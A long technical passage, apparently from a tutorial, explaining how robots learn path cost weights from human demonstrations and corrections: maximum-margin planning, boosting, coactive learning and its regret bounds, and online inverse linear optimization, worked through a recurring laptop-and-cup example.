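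A learned cost function can also be wrong even when the planned path matches the keyframes. In a simulation, the researchers placed five keyframes near two gates that a drone was supposed to fly through. One cost function used the drone's squared distance from each of the four gateposts, and the algorithm could choose the sign of each weight. The planned path followed the keyframes fairly well, but all four weights attracted the drone to the posts. When the researchers allowed only weights that repelled the drone, it avoided every post but passed far from the keyframes. A person who wants a drone to fly between two posts probably doesn't want it to be attracted to them, and with a different arrangement of posts, that attraction could make it crash.

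### How much of a path is enough

A short segment of a demonstration is sometimes enough to recover the cost weights. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, worked out when an unbroken piece of an optimal path determines them. If a path is optimal, no small change to the motor inputs can lower its cost, and this gives one equation for each input at each time step. The unknowns in these equations are the weights and one number per state variable, which describes how the cost of the rest of the path would change if that variable were slightly different at the end of the segment. The algorithm solves for these numbers along with the weights, so it doesn't have to estimate the rest of the path.

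With q features, n state variables and m inputs, there are q + n unknowns. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so q + n − 1 independent equations are enough. The segment therefore needs at least (q + n − 1)/m steps. For a simulated arm with two features, four state variables and two motors, this is 2.5, which rounds up to three steps.

In practice, measurement noise means the algorithm needs many more steps. The arm's movement lasted one second and had 2,000 steps. The algorithm needed an average of 65 steps at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest, or about 3% to 14% of the movement, and it recovered the weights to within 0.2%. Adding four irrelevant features also raised the average, from 101 steps to 414 at the middle noise level.

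Accounting for the unseen future made a large difference. On a simpler system with 100 time steps, Jin and colleagues compared their algorithm with older methods that treat the observed segment as if nothing came after it. The older methods needed to observe about 25 steps to find the right weights when observation began at step 1, and about 60 when it began at step 3. When it began later, they gave wrong weights unless the observed segment ran to the end of the path. The new algorithm needed about 20 steps wherever observation began.

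These figures depend on strong conditions. The path must be optimal, the robot must know exactly how its inputs affect its motion, and the feature list must include every feature that matters. The segment must also be informative, since a stationary arm reveals almost nothing about its cost function. If two different sets of weights explain the whole path equally well, the robot can't distinguish them from any segment of it. A person dragging a seven-jointed arm around a laptop is unlikely to produce an optimal path, so a real robot will probably need much more than 14% of a path, and preferably fragments from several scenes.

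## Maximum-margin planning, for paths meant as the best

Once a person has given the robot a whole path, the robot needs a rule for changing its weights. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed one for outdoor mobile robots in *Maximum Margin Planning*. Full demonstrations are easier to give for these robots than for a robot arm, because an engineer can draw the route on a map.

Maximum-margin planning assumes that the person's path is the best one. It looks for weights that give this path a lower cost than every other path, by a margin.

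### A margin that grows with the difference

If the only requirement is that the person's path cost no more than any other, the robot can meet it without learning anything. Setting every weight to zero makes every path cost zero, which satisfies the requirement.

Ratliff and colleagues therefore require a gap, called a margin, between the cost of the person's path and the cost of each alternative. The margin is structured, meaning that its size depends on a loss L(ξ), which measures how much path ξ differs from the person's path. The person's own path has a loss of 0. On a map, the simplest loss counts the cells that a path visits and the person's path does not. A smoothed version, which assigns a smaller loss to cells near the person's path, worked somewhat better. A path that strays by a cell or two may then cost almost the same as the person's, while a completely different route has to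 cost much more.

Suppose there are N scenes, and ξᵢ is the person's path in scene i. Written in costs, the problem is

minimize (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ ζᵢ

subject to w·Φ(ξᵢ) ≤ w·Φ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ) + ζᵢ for every path ξ in scene i.

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and it keeps them small. Without it the margin would be meaningless, because doubling all the weights doubles every gap without changing the plan. People are not always consistent, so the slack ζᵢ lets the person's path in scene i miss its margin, with a penalty. The number λ sets how much keeping the weights small matters compared with avoiding violations.

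In the laptop scene, suppose the person demonstrates C, and A and B each have a loss of 0.5. Under the person's true weights, (1, 2), B's cost is only 0.2 higher than C's, which is less than the required margin of 0.5. Scaling the weights up to (2.5, 5) keeps the same preferences and meets the margin.

### Why one call to the planner is enough

A map has an enormous number of paths, and each one adds a constraint. For any given weights, though, only the tightest constraint in each scene matters. It belongs to the path with the lowest value of cost minus loss. At the solution, the slack is exactly the amount by which the person's path misses this constraint, so we can put that amount straight into the objective:

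R(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ [w·Φ(ξᵢ) − min over ξ of (w·Φ(ξ) − Lᵢ(ξ))]

This is the hinge-loss form. The bracket is zero when the person's path beats every alternative by the full margin, and positive otherwise.

The robot can compute the minimum inside the bracket with its ordinary planner, because the loss adds up step by step along a path, just as the cost does. It subtracts each step's loss from its cost and plans with the altered costs. This is called loss-augmented planning. It lowers the costs of the wrong paths during training, so the weights have to favour the person's path even against these reduced costs.

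The same call also shows which way to move the weights. For any single path ξ, the quantity w·Φ(ξᵢ) − w·Φ(ξ) + Lᵢ(ξ) is a linear function of w, and the bracket is the largest of these functions. Its graph is therefore a convex surface made of flat pieces that meet at creases. On a flat piece, the slope is that of the path on top, which the planner has just found. At a crease, two paths tie and there is no single gradient, but the slope of either path will do. Such a slope is a subgradient: it defines a flat surface that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. If ξᵢ* is the path the planner returns for scene i, one subgradient of R is

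(1/N) Σ [Φ(ξᵢ) − Φ(ξᵢ*)] + λw

Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the problem as a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. They report that path-planning problems are often too large for such software even to represent, but that the subgradient method solves them quickly.

### The algorithm, step by step

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. In each scene, subtract the loss from the costs and run the planner to get ξᵢ*.
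3. Calculate the feature difference Φ(ξᵢ*) − Φ(ξᵢ) in each scene and average over the scenes.
4. Multiply the current weights by 1 − αλ and add α times the average difference, where α is the step size.
5. If the new weights break a rule the designer has set, move them back to weights that obey it.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 raises the cost of features that the planner's path has more of and lowers the cost of features that the person's path has more of. The factor 1 − αλ regularizes the weights by shrinking them a little each time. Regularization makes the method sensitive to units. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that a feature with ten times the range of another tends to dominate, because it can have the same effect on cost with a much smaller weight.

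Step 5 is called projection. The search algorithm A*, which finds the lowest-cost route through a graph, needs every step of the route to have a positive cost. If all the features are positive or zero, the designer can set any negative weight to zero. A stricter rule sets a positive minimum cost for every step, and the learning algorithm approximates the projection by repeatedly fixing the worst violation. A* runs on the altered costs during training, so those costs must also be positive.

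In the laptop scene, projection keeps the planner from learning to reward longer paths. If training starts from (1, 0) instead of zero, with C as the target, a step size of 1 and no regularization, the first update again gives (0.4, 0.8). The robot would now choose C, but not by the full margin, so training continues. With the loss subtracted, the planner picks B, and the weights become (0, 1.1). The next update would give (−0.4, 1.4), and the negative first weight would reward longer paths. Projection sets that weight to zero, giving (0, 1.4), and training then stops at (0, 1.7).

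Those weights pick C, but they give length no weight, so the robot would accept any detour to avoid the slightest exposure. The demonstration cannot correct this because C is the longest path in the scene, so choosing it gives no sign that the person minds length. A second demonstration, in a room where the person takes the shorter path, would help. Prior knowledge would also help, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich let the designer add it as a constraint on the weights or as a starting belief that regularization pulls towards. If the designer requires a weight of at least 1 on length, the smallest weights that meet both margins are (1, 3).

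### What the theory guarantees

With a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, each step multiplies the squared distance to the weights that minimize R by at most 1 − αλ, until it reaches a remainder of at most αC²/λ, where C is an upper limit on the length of the subgradient. If αλ is 0.01, about 460 steps reduce the starting error to a hundredth. Halving α halves the remainder but roughly doubles the number of steps. If the step size shrinks as r/t, where t counts the steps and r is a constant, the weights converge to the minimizer, but more slowly. The objective can rise on some steps, because the algorithm fixes its step sizes in advance and doesn't check whether each step helped. The weights that minimize R may also differ from the person's.

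The paper also covers an online setting, which is closer to how a robot receives corrections. In each round the robot sees a new scene, plans a path and then observes the correct path or, in a variant the paper mentions in passing, the corrections to the path it suggested. It makes one update per round. Suppose some weights w* would meet every margin in all n rounds. Then the total planning loss, which is the sum of the losses of the paths the robot chose, is at most

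(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖²

The paper sets λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n) and states the result as

‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n))

The stated constant is half what the first formula gives, because with this λ each of the formula's two terms equals ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich later printed the same two formulas in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*.

The smaller constant is probably the right one. The proof uses the bound (G²/2H) log(n + 1) from Hazan, Kalai and colleagues' *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*. G is an upper limit on the length of the subgradient, and H is a lower limit on the curvature of the objective, which here is λ. If G is 1, this bound is at most half the first term above. The regularization term, (λ/2)‖w*‖² per round, adds up to half the second. Adding the two halves gives the stated result.

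However, setting G to 1 is a strong assumption, because the paper assumes that each state's feature vector has length at most 1, but the subgradient compares feature totals over whole paths. Over 100 states, those totals could be as large as 100, and the bound grows in proportion to G.

The bound grows at the same rate whichever constant is right. With ‖w*‖ = 1, the stated bound allows a total loss of 24 after 100 rounds and 320 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.24 to 0.03. If no weights meet every margin, the 2007 follow-up adds the total shortfall of the best available weights to the bound, and this shortfall may keep growing in proportion to n.

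Planning loss measures how much the robot's path differs from the person's, so it is zero when the robot copies the person exactly, even if the person's path was poor. These bounds limit regret, the robot's extra true cost, only if the person's path is the best.

### Finding routes on real maps

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on grid maps where a robot can move from each cell to its eight neighbours. They used A* as the planner and squared the penalty, so larger violations produce larger steps.

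In one experiment, the features came from a satellite image sorted into five colour classes, and the planner learned from a single example path. When that path followed a road, the planner followed roads in a different region, and when it kept to the trees, the planner did too. Another experiment used laser readings from a helicopter. The learned routes in new regions kept to roads, avoided buildings and grass, and often closely matched the person's route.

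The researchers compared this with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that predicted the next move from the features around the robot. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. That is unsurprising, because even at 85% it would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time if its errors were independent. For the second, a trainer who knew how the planner worked and had already seen the costs that maximum-margin planning produced labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost. The resulting map looked right but gave significantly worse routes, which shows that judging a cost function by eye can be misleading. The paper mostly shows typical results as pictures, so it gives little evidence of how often the method fails.

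*Learning to Search* reports stronger evidence from field trials of Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. The team used a later version of the method to interpret overhead images and laser scans. They ran the same courses with learned cost maps and with maps engineers had tuned by hand, and scored each run by the cost Crusher's own sensors recorded along the way.

| Course | Cost map | Distance, km | Average speed, m/s | Total cost | Highest cost |
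|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. Two courses are a small sample, and the total cost comes from a cost function that engineers built for the onboard sensors. But Crusher also covered more than 600 km in monitored tests with learned maps, which shows the approach works outside a laboratory.

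All of this work used two-dimensional maps, where a planner can find the lowest-cost path exactly. Planners for a seven-jointed arm usually find only an approximate one. The 2007 follow-up proves that the online bound tolerates a certain kind of error in the subgradient, but an approximate planner's errors are not quite of that kind. The guarantees are therefore weaker for the arm in the laptop scene.

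### Adding features by boosting

A weighted sum is limited by its features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues) introduced MMPBoost, which extends maximum-margin planning to build new features. Boosting improves a model by adding simple parts one at a time, each meant to correct the remaining mistakes.

The algorithm fits weights to the current features and runs the loss-augmented planner. It labels the places on the planner's path +1, because their cost should rise, and the places on the person's path −1, because their cost should fall. It then trains a simple classifier to predict these labels from the basic measurements. It applies the classifier to every cell of every map, adds the output as a new feature, and repeats the process.

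In one test, the only basic features were a grey satellite image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. No weighted sum of these can pick out a road, so the linear method gave nearly uniform costs and almost straight routes. MMPBoost matched human routes well in a new region, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also beat the linear method when the latter had extra hand-designed features.

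Another test used 301 examples from several kilometres of driving by an experienced remote operator. After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs gave paths closer to the operator's than did the costs engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The comparison seems to use the same examples the system learned from, which favours the learned costs. The researchers also had to assume that, at each moment, the next 10 metres the operator drove were the path the operator intended.

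One weakness is that each classifier learns from only two paths per scene, the person's and the planner's. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with its own method, which considers every state when it chooses features.

LEARCH ("learning to search"), the version used on Crusher, adjusts the logarithm of the cost and then takes the exponential. This keeps costs positive without projection and lets them range over several orders of magnitude. On a map where the linear method barely improved on the shortest route, LEARCH learned the person's behaviour within six rounds, even though it used a weighted sum inside the exponential.

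### When the target is only an improvement

A robot that uses this method to learn from corrections treats each corrected path as the best possible path. Suppose the person in the laptop scene pushes the arm from A to B, and the robot takes B as its target. A and C each have a loss of 0.5, the step size is 1, and there is no regularization.

| Weights | Path the robot would carry out | Path picked with the loss subtracted | Change in weights |
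|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | A | (−0.2, +0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | B | A | (−0.2, +0.5) |
| (0.6, 1.0) | C | C | (+0.4, −0.3) |
| (1.0, 0.7) | B | A | (−0.2, +0.5) |

After two updates, the robot would choose C, which is what the person wants. The next update takes it back to B.

At (0.6, 1.0), C costs 0.96 and B costs 1.02. With B as the target, C should cost at least 0.5 more than B, so the algorithm treats choosing C as a mistake. C is longer than B and exposes the laptop less, so the update raises the cost of length and lowers the cost of exposure, which is the opposite of what the person wants.

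We can check each update against the person's true weights. Multiplying the feature difference by (1, 2) gives the true cost of the planner's path minus the true cost of the target. For A and B this is 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8, which is positive, so the update moves the weights in a direction the person would agree with. For C and B it is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the update moves them the wrong way. This can only happen when the planner finds a path with a lower true cost than the target, which is impossible if the target is the best path.

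Repeating the updates makes the result worse. If we break the one tie in favour of A, the robot would choose C after the second, fourth and sixth updates and B after every later one. The weights stop changing after 24 updates, at (3.4, 2.4), where B beats both alternatives by the full margin. We can't detect this problem from the online guarantee, because some weights meet every margin. Under the guarantee, the robot will learn to copy B, and it does, with a regret of 0.2 every time it carries the cup.

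There may also be no weights that give the corrected path the lowest cost. *Learning to Search* gives the example of a person who draws a needlessly wide curve around an obstacle on uniform grass. Cutting the corner always has a lower cost, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass to favor the long route, which can spoil what it learned from other examples. The remedy is to scale the visit counts of the two paths to the same size before comparing them, so that two routes over identical ground produce no update.

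A remedy meant for people who are slightly inconsistent also helps with the pull-back. The algorithm replaces the person's path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it. If the corridor around B is wide enough to include C, the target switches from B to C at (0.6, 1.0). The planner's path then matches the target, so the weights don't change. In tests on overhead maps, corridors improved the results as long as they were not too wide. A wide corridor discards detail that the person may have intended, so someone who wanted B would get C. Corridors also make the objective non-convex, so the algorithm can settle on poor weights, although the researchers found this was not a problem with more than a few examples.

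Treating the corrected path as the best one is harmless if the person can produce the best path. Someone who can redraw a route on a map until satisfied comes close to this, but someone dragging a heavy robot arm probably does not.

It can also be harmless if the robot uses each correction once and the person keeps correcting. In the laptop scene, the robot takes B after one update towards it. If the person then pushes it to C, one update towards C gives (0.4, 0.8), and the robot takes C from then on. But a robot that stores both corrections and trains on them repeatedly cannot satisfy both, because B and C would each have to cost 0.5 less than the other.

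More data will not necessarily fix the problem. Corrections that sometimes go too far and sometimes not far enough may roughly cancel out, but people who get tired of pushing will nearly always stop short, and the robot will learn to do the same.

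## Coactive learning, for paths that are only better

Someone who drags a robot's arm from path A to path B may know that path C would be even better. In coactive learning, the robot assumes only that B is better than A, and its average regret still has an upper bound that shrinks with use. Shivaswamy and Joachims developed the method for search engines and film recommendations in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), and added several variants of the algorithm in *Coactive Learning* (2015).

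### How the weights change

Each round has three steps.

1. The robot sees a scene and plans the path ξ_r that has the lowest cost under its current weights.
2. The person returns a path ξ_h that they like better, or leaves the plan alone.
3. The robot adds the feature difference to its weights: w ← w + Φ(ξ_r) − Φ(ξ_h).

Shivaswamy and Joachims call this rule the preference perceptron, after the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that also corrects its weights by addition. The rule has no margin or loss, so the planner runs on the robot's ordinary costs.

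In the laptop scene, two corrections are enough:

| Round | Weights | Robot's path | Regret | Person's path | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | A | 1.0 | B | (−0.2, +0.5) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.5) | B | 0.2 | C | (−0.4, +0.3) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.8) | C | 0 | C | none |

The final weights point in the same direction as the person's, (1, 2), but only by coincidence, since any ratio above 4/3 would have selected C.

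The robot should use each correction only once. The rule compares the person's path with the path the robot would choose now, and with weights of (0.4, 0.8) the robot no longer chooses A. If it kept replaying the first correction after round 3, three more updates would bring the weights to (−0.2, 2.3), making the weight on length negative.

Negative weights can also appear without any replay. The original algorithm starts with every weight at zero, so all three paths tie. If the robot happens to pick A and the person corrects it to B, the weights become (−0.2, 0.5). The regret guarantee still holds, but a planner such as A* cannot work with negative costs. Shivaswamy and Joachims also give a version that multiplies instead of adding:

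wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(η(Φᵢ(ξ_r) − Φᵢ(ξ_h))) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. Weights that start positive stay positive. The regret bound for this version grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps when a robot measures many features and the person cares about few of them.

### How much better the path has to be

If the person improved every path by a hair's breadth, the robot would learn very slowly. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure the improvement against the regret. Write w* for the person's true weights. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

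w*·Φ(ξ_r) − w*·Φ(ξ_h) ≥ α × regret

The left side is the true improvement, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1, the person always returns the best path. With α = 0.1, they close at least a tenth of the gap between the robot's path and the best one. In the laptop scene, the person closes 0.8 of the gap in round 1 and all of it in round 2, so α is 0.8. The robot does not need the value of α, which appears only in the analysis.

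People sometimes fall short of this, so the general definition includes a slack sₜ for each round t:

improvement = α × regret − sₜ

Suppose the person gets the robot to B and then stops correcting it. Every later round has an improvement of 0 and a regret of 0.2, so with α = 0.8 the slack is 0.16. If instead the robot is taking C and someone bumps the arm into B, the improvement is −0.2 and the regret is 0, so the slack is 0.2. The 2015 paper allows negative slack, which the 2012 paper did not, so an unusually good correction can offset a poor one.

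With enough slack, this definition fits any feedback, even random pushes, so we can learn something about a person from feedback that fits it only if the slack is small.

### Why the average regret falls

Let Dₜ be the feature difference in round t, and let R be an upper limit on the length of any path's feature vector. The weights start at w₁ = 0. The proof shows that the weight vector cannot grow very long, although every good correction increases its component in the direction of the true weights.

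1. **The weights grow slowly.** Since wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Dₜ, the squared length is ‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·Dₜ + ‖Dₜ‖². The middle term is twice the cost of the robot's path minus the cost of the person's, both under the robot's own weights. It cannot be positive, because the planner has found the cheapest path under those weights. The last term is at most (2R)². After T rounds, then, ‖w_{T+1}‖² ≤ 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.
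2. **The true direction records the improvements.** Multiplying the final weights by w* gives w*·w_{T+1} = Σ w*·Dₜ, which is the total true improvement over all T rounds.
3. **The two facts limit each other.** The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the total improvement is at most 2R‖w*‖√T.
4. **Improvement turns into regret.** By the definition of slack, the total improvement is α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives

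average regret ≤ (1/αT) Σ sₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

The proof does not require the person's path to be the best, or the scenes to resemble each other. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, the slack term disappears and average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T. If the person gives up at B, the slack term settles at 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, exactly the robot's remaining regret. The same bound holds for expected regret if the feedback is α-informative only on average over the person's choices. If the robot saves up k corrections and applies them together, the bound's second term is √k times as large.

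The proof needs the planner's exact optimum only in step 1. If the planner sometimes returned a path that cost up to ε more than the person's under the current weights, the squared length of the weights could grow by an extra 2ε per round. A fixed ε would do little harm, because the length would still grow as √T. But path costs increase as the weights get longer, so if the planner's error is a fixed percentage of the cost, ε grows too. The weights could then lengthen by a constant amount in every round, and the bound would level off above zero.

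### How loose the bound is

In the laptop scene, R is 1.6, ‖w*‖ is √5 and α is 0.8. After 100 rounds the bound is

2 × 1.6 × √5 / (0.8 × 10) ≈ 0.89

Starting at (1, 0) instead of zero lowers the bound to 0.88. The robot's regret is 1.0 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and zero after that, so its average over 100 rounds is 0.012. A robot that always took A would average 1.0, which is not much above the bound. The bound takes 2,000 rounds to fall to 0.2, the average regret of always taking B.

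Most of the gap comes from step 1, which assumes a feature difference of length 2R in every round. Here 2R is 3.2, but the two most different paths, A and C, differ by only 1.0. Using 1.0 would lower the bound to 0.28. The rest of the gap comes mainly from assuming an update in every round, when this robot stops changing after two.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. In each round of their construction, the system chooses between two options that differ only in one feature, which appeared in no earlier round. Whichever option the system picks, the other is better by 2/√T under the true weights. The person always returns the best option, so α is 1, but this feedback doesn't help the system in later rounds. Its average regret is therefore 2/√T, which equals the upper bound.

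This argument uses as many features as there are rounds. An arm with 20 features that runs for 10,000 rounds would revisit the same features hundreds of times, so we can't use this argument to infer how fast the arm could learn.

### Faster rates with a fixed set of features

Papers on online inverse linear optimization study almost the same exchange with a fixed number of features, d. The learner proposes an option, sees which one the person chooses, and infers the weights from that choice. These papers report total regret, for which the preference perceptron's bound grows as √T.

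Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, were motivated by a map service that suggests a route and then observes which one the driver takes. Their algorithm keeps the set of all weights that fit the driver's choices so far, and plans with the weights at the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged copy of that set. When the driver takes another route, that choice rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Any flat boundary through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so the choice removes a large share of the possible weights.

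Enlarging the set by a border of width 1/T keeps its volume at or above that of a ball of radius 1/T. Each round in which the regret could be substantial removes at least a tenth of the enlarged volume, so the number of such rounds grows only as d log T. The remaining rounds each add so little regret that their total does not grow with T. Total regret is therefore of order d log T.

The set gains a constraint every round, which makes its centre slow to compute. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimated that the work per round grows at least as fast as d⁵T³. They reached the same regret with the online Newton step, which stores a d × d matrix instead of the set, so the work per round does not grow with T.

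Both results assume that the person returns the best path every time, an assumption coactive learning was designed to avoid. Sakaue and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect feedback, but it measures regret against the path the person returned. If the person always returns a path that scores 0.2 below the best path, the robot learns to do about as well as the person, and its regret against the best path could stay near 0.2.

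Gollapudi and colleagues found that weaker feedback can lead to very high regret. In one version of their problem, the system offers two routes and the driver takes one at least as good as the better of them. For some sets of routes, every algorithm's total regret grows in proportion to T until it is exponential in d. However, the driver's route may be no improvement on the better one offered, whereas α-informative feedback requires some improvement.

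In early 2026 it was still an open problem whether total regret could stay finite for ever without growing exponentially in d, according to *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026). Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, credit Dewasurendra with solving it through a method that is far too slow to run, and then give a fast one. Let u be the feature difference scaled to length 1. Their algorithm makes two updates in each round:

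H ← H + (τ/q) u uᵀ, with q = √(uᵀH⁻¹u)

w ← w + aH⁻¹u

The numbers τ and a are fixed in advance. The matrix H records which directions past corrections have covered, so the robot takes large steps in new directions and small steps in familiar ones. The new part is the division by q. With a single feature, it makes the squared steps shrink as 1/t² instead of 1/t, so their sum stays finite rather than growing as log T.

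Cai and colleagues require only that the person's path be at least as good as the robot's, and they measure regret against the person's path. If the feedback is also strictly α-informative, dividing by α as in step 4 above limits total regret against the best path to about 21dR‖w*‖/α. This bound is lower than the preference perceptron's only after about 108d² rounds, which is 432 rounds for the two features in the laptop scene and 10,800 for ten features. The preference perceptron is the simpler rule, and it gives the better guarantee to a person who expects to correct a robot a few dozen times.

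Their method also tolerates corrections that make the path worse. Its performance worsens in proportion to the total harm, and the designer has to supply an upper limit on that harm beforehand. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the main result, including its proof, from a single prompt, and the researchers then verified it.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the growth in expected regret from d to √d, the slowest possible. The method needs exactly optimal feedback, and nobody has shown that it can run in reasonable time. The bound's stated constant, which Sakaue did not try to reduce, is about two million. With that constant, the bound is lower than the one from Cai and colleagues only for robots with more than ten billion features.

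| Method | Growth of total regret | What the person returns | Regret measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | √T | A path that closes a share α of the gap | The best path |
| Centre of gravity | d log T | The best path | The best path |
| Online Newton step | d log T | The best path | The best path |
| Steps divided by q | d | A path at least as good as the robot's | The person's path |
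| Matrix weights | √d | The best path | The best path |

The 2015 paper by Shivaswamy and Joachims also contains an algorithm whose average regret falls as log(T)/T. It applies to strongly convex losses, which rise at an increasing rate as the path gets worse. The result does not cover ordinary regret, because ordinary regret rises linearly.

### Whether people really return something better

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested their main assumption on data from 16 undergraduates, who each used Google to answer the same ten questions. For each question, the researchers took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. Five other people ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers used those rankings to score each list. The rearranged list scored higher than the original for about 60% of queries and lower for about 10%. The other 30% were ties, mostly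 because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all.

About a third of the students saw the top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw them with the first two swapped. Their clicks still produced better lists. This is encouraging for robots because their early plans may be poor, and poor plans are easier to improve.

The imbalance between 60% and 10% is too large to be chance if the queries are independent (p < 0.0001), but several queries came from each student, so the real uncertainty is greater. The study checked only whether the new list was better and did not estimate α. Clicking also takes almost no effort, unlike holding and steering a robot arm.

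Jain and colleagues tried coactive learning on robot arms in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. People taught a PR2 to do household chores and a Baxter to work at a grocery checkout by re-ranking paths or moving waypoints. The robots had separate weights for how the arm moved through its surroundings and for how close the carried object came to other things, such as a knife to a person. Users trained the robots in a few minutes with a few rounds of feedback.

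The most useful comparison for a designer is with an online form of maximum-margin planning, which retrained on all the feedback so far and treated every improved path as the best one. Jain and colleagues scored both methods by how well they ranked paths that an expert had rated, and coactive learning did much better in both settings. This agrees with the laptop example, where maximum-margin planning went back to B. But the methods differ in both their update rule and their reuse of old feedback, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

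### When the planner finds only a local optimum

The robots that Jain and colleagues used sample a set of paths and pick the one with the lowest cost, rather than searching every possible path. A person can easily move a waypoint to somewhere no sampled path went, and the new path may have a lower cost under the robot's current weights than the path the robot picked. Step 1 of the proof then fails, because the robot's path does not have the lowest cost under its own weights.

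*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extends the theory to planners of this kind. It assumes that the planner's solution is a local optimum, meaning no single small edit would improve it under the current weights. The person then improves the solution one edit at a time, with each edit lowering the true cost by at least κ, and stops when no such edit remains.

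To restore step 1, the robot searches back through the sequence of edited paths and learns from the most recent one that scores no better than its own plan under its current weights. Such a path always exists because the first edit started from a local optimum.

Goetschalckx and colleagues count the person's edits instead of regret. For the preference perceptron, the average number of edits per scene is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). They also tried multiplying the feature difference by the number of edits, so that plans needing more repair lead to larger updates. With Cₜ for the number of edits in round t, this gives

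Σ Cₜ² ≤ 4R²‖w*‖² / κ²

The right side does not contain T, so the person eventually no longer has to edit. If the robot learns from an earlier path in the sequence, Cₜ counts only the edits up to that path, but the bound still limits the number of scenes that need any editing. The bound is very loose for our example. With κ = 0.2, it allows up to 1,280 edits in the laptop scene, where two were enough.

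A robot that gets no more edits may still have high regret. Someone with a κ of 0.3 would leave the robot at B for good, because moving to C gains only 0.2. The robot might also pass a laptop on the wrong side, where every small change makes the path worse even though a completely different route would be better.

The researchers tested four update rules with simulated experts, averaging over ten runs. In one task, the planner had to cross a seven-dimensional cube from corner to corner by one of 5,040 routes, looking only two steps ahead. The simulated expert then reordered three moves at a time. Multiplying the update by the number of edits worked best on this task and on another, which was to find a low-cost round trip through 20 points.

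The edit-weighted version did worst in a task with four travellers and 40 points when the planner had access to every feature, but best when some features were hidden. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the first few plans needed so many edits that the updates moved the weights too far. In a search-ranking task, the ordinary preference perceptron did best, but the edit-weighted version did almost as well when the expert was limited to between 5 and 15 edits per list. A designer who weights updates by effort should probably cap their size.

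The other two rules changed the weights just enough to make the latest correction win by a set margin. They generally did worse, which the researchers attributed to overfitting the last example. All of these experts were built to follow the assumed procedure, so the tests cannot show whether people edit this way.

### When the person cares about something the robot does not measure

Every guarantee so far assumes that some weights on the robot's features match what the person wants. Suppose the robot in the laptop scene measures only length and starts with a weight of 1. If the person corrects A to C, the weight falls from 1 to 0.4, and the robot still picks A. A second correction lowers the weight to −0.2. Because the weight is now negative, the robot picks C, the longest path, and it would take the longest path in every other room too.

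If the person replaces a long path there with a short one, the weight rises again. No single weight on length can satisfy both corrections, and more of the same feedback will only move it back and forth.

Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, let the system ask for a reason as well as an improvement. The person might explain that the new path keeps the cup away from the laptop, and the system adds that criterion as a feature. This version also has a proven bound on average regret. In our example, the corrections to C would then count towards the weight on exposure, and the correction in the other room towards the weight on length.

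This helps only if the person can put the reason into words and the robot can measure it. People can easily say that a cup should stay away from a laptop, but they find it harder to explain why one way of handing over a knife feels threatening, even if they could immediately show a better way.

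## Gradient-based preference learning and how the update rules compare

Coactive learning adds the whole feature difference to the weights after every correction, even if the weights already favoured the person's path. Gradient-based preference learning takes a smaller step the more strongly the current weights predicted the person's choice. It usually computes that prediction with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

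### The Bradley-Terry model and its gradient

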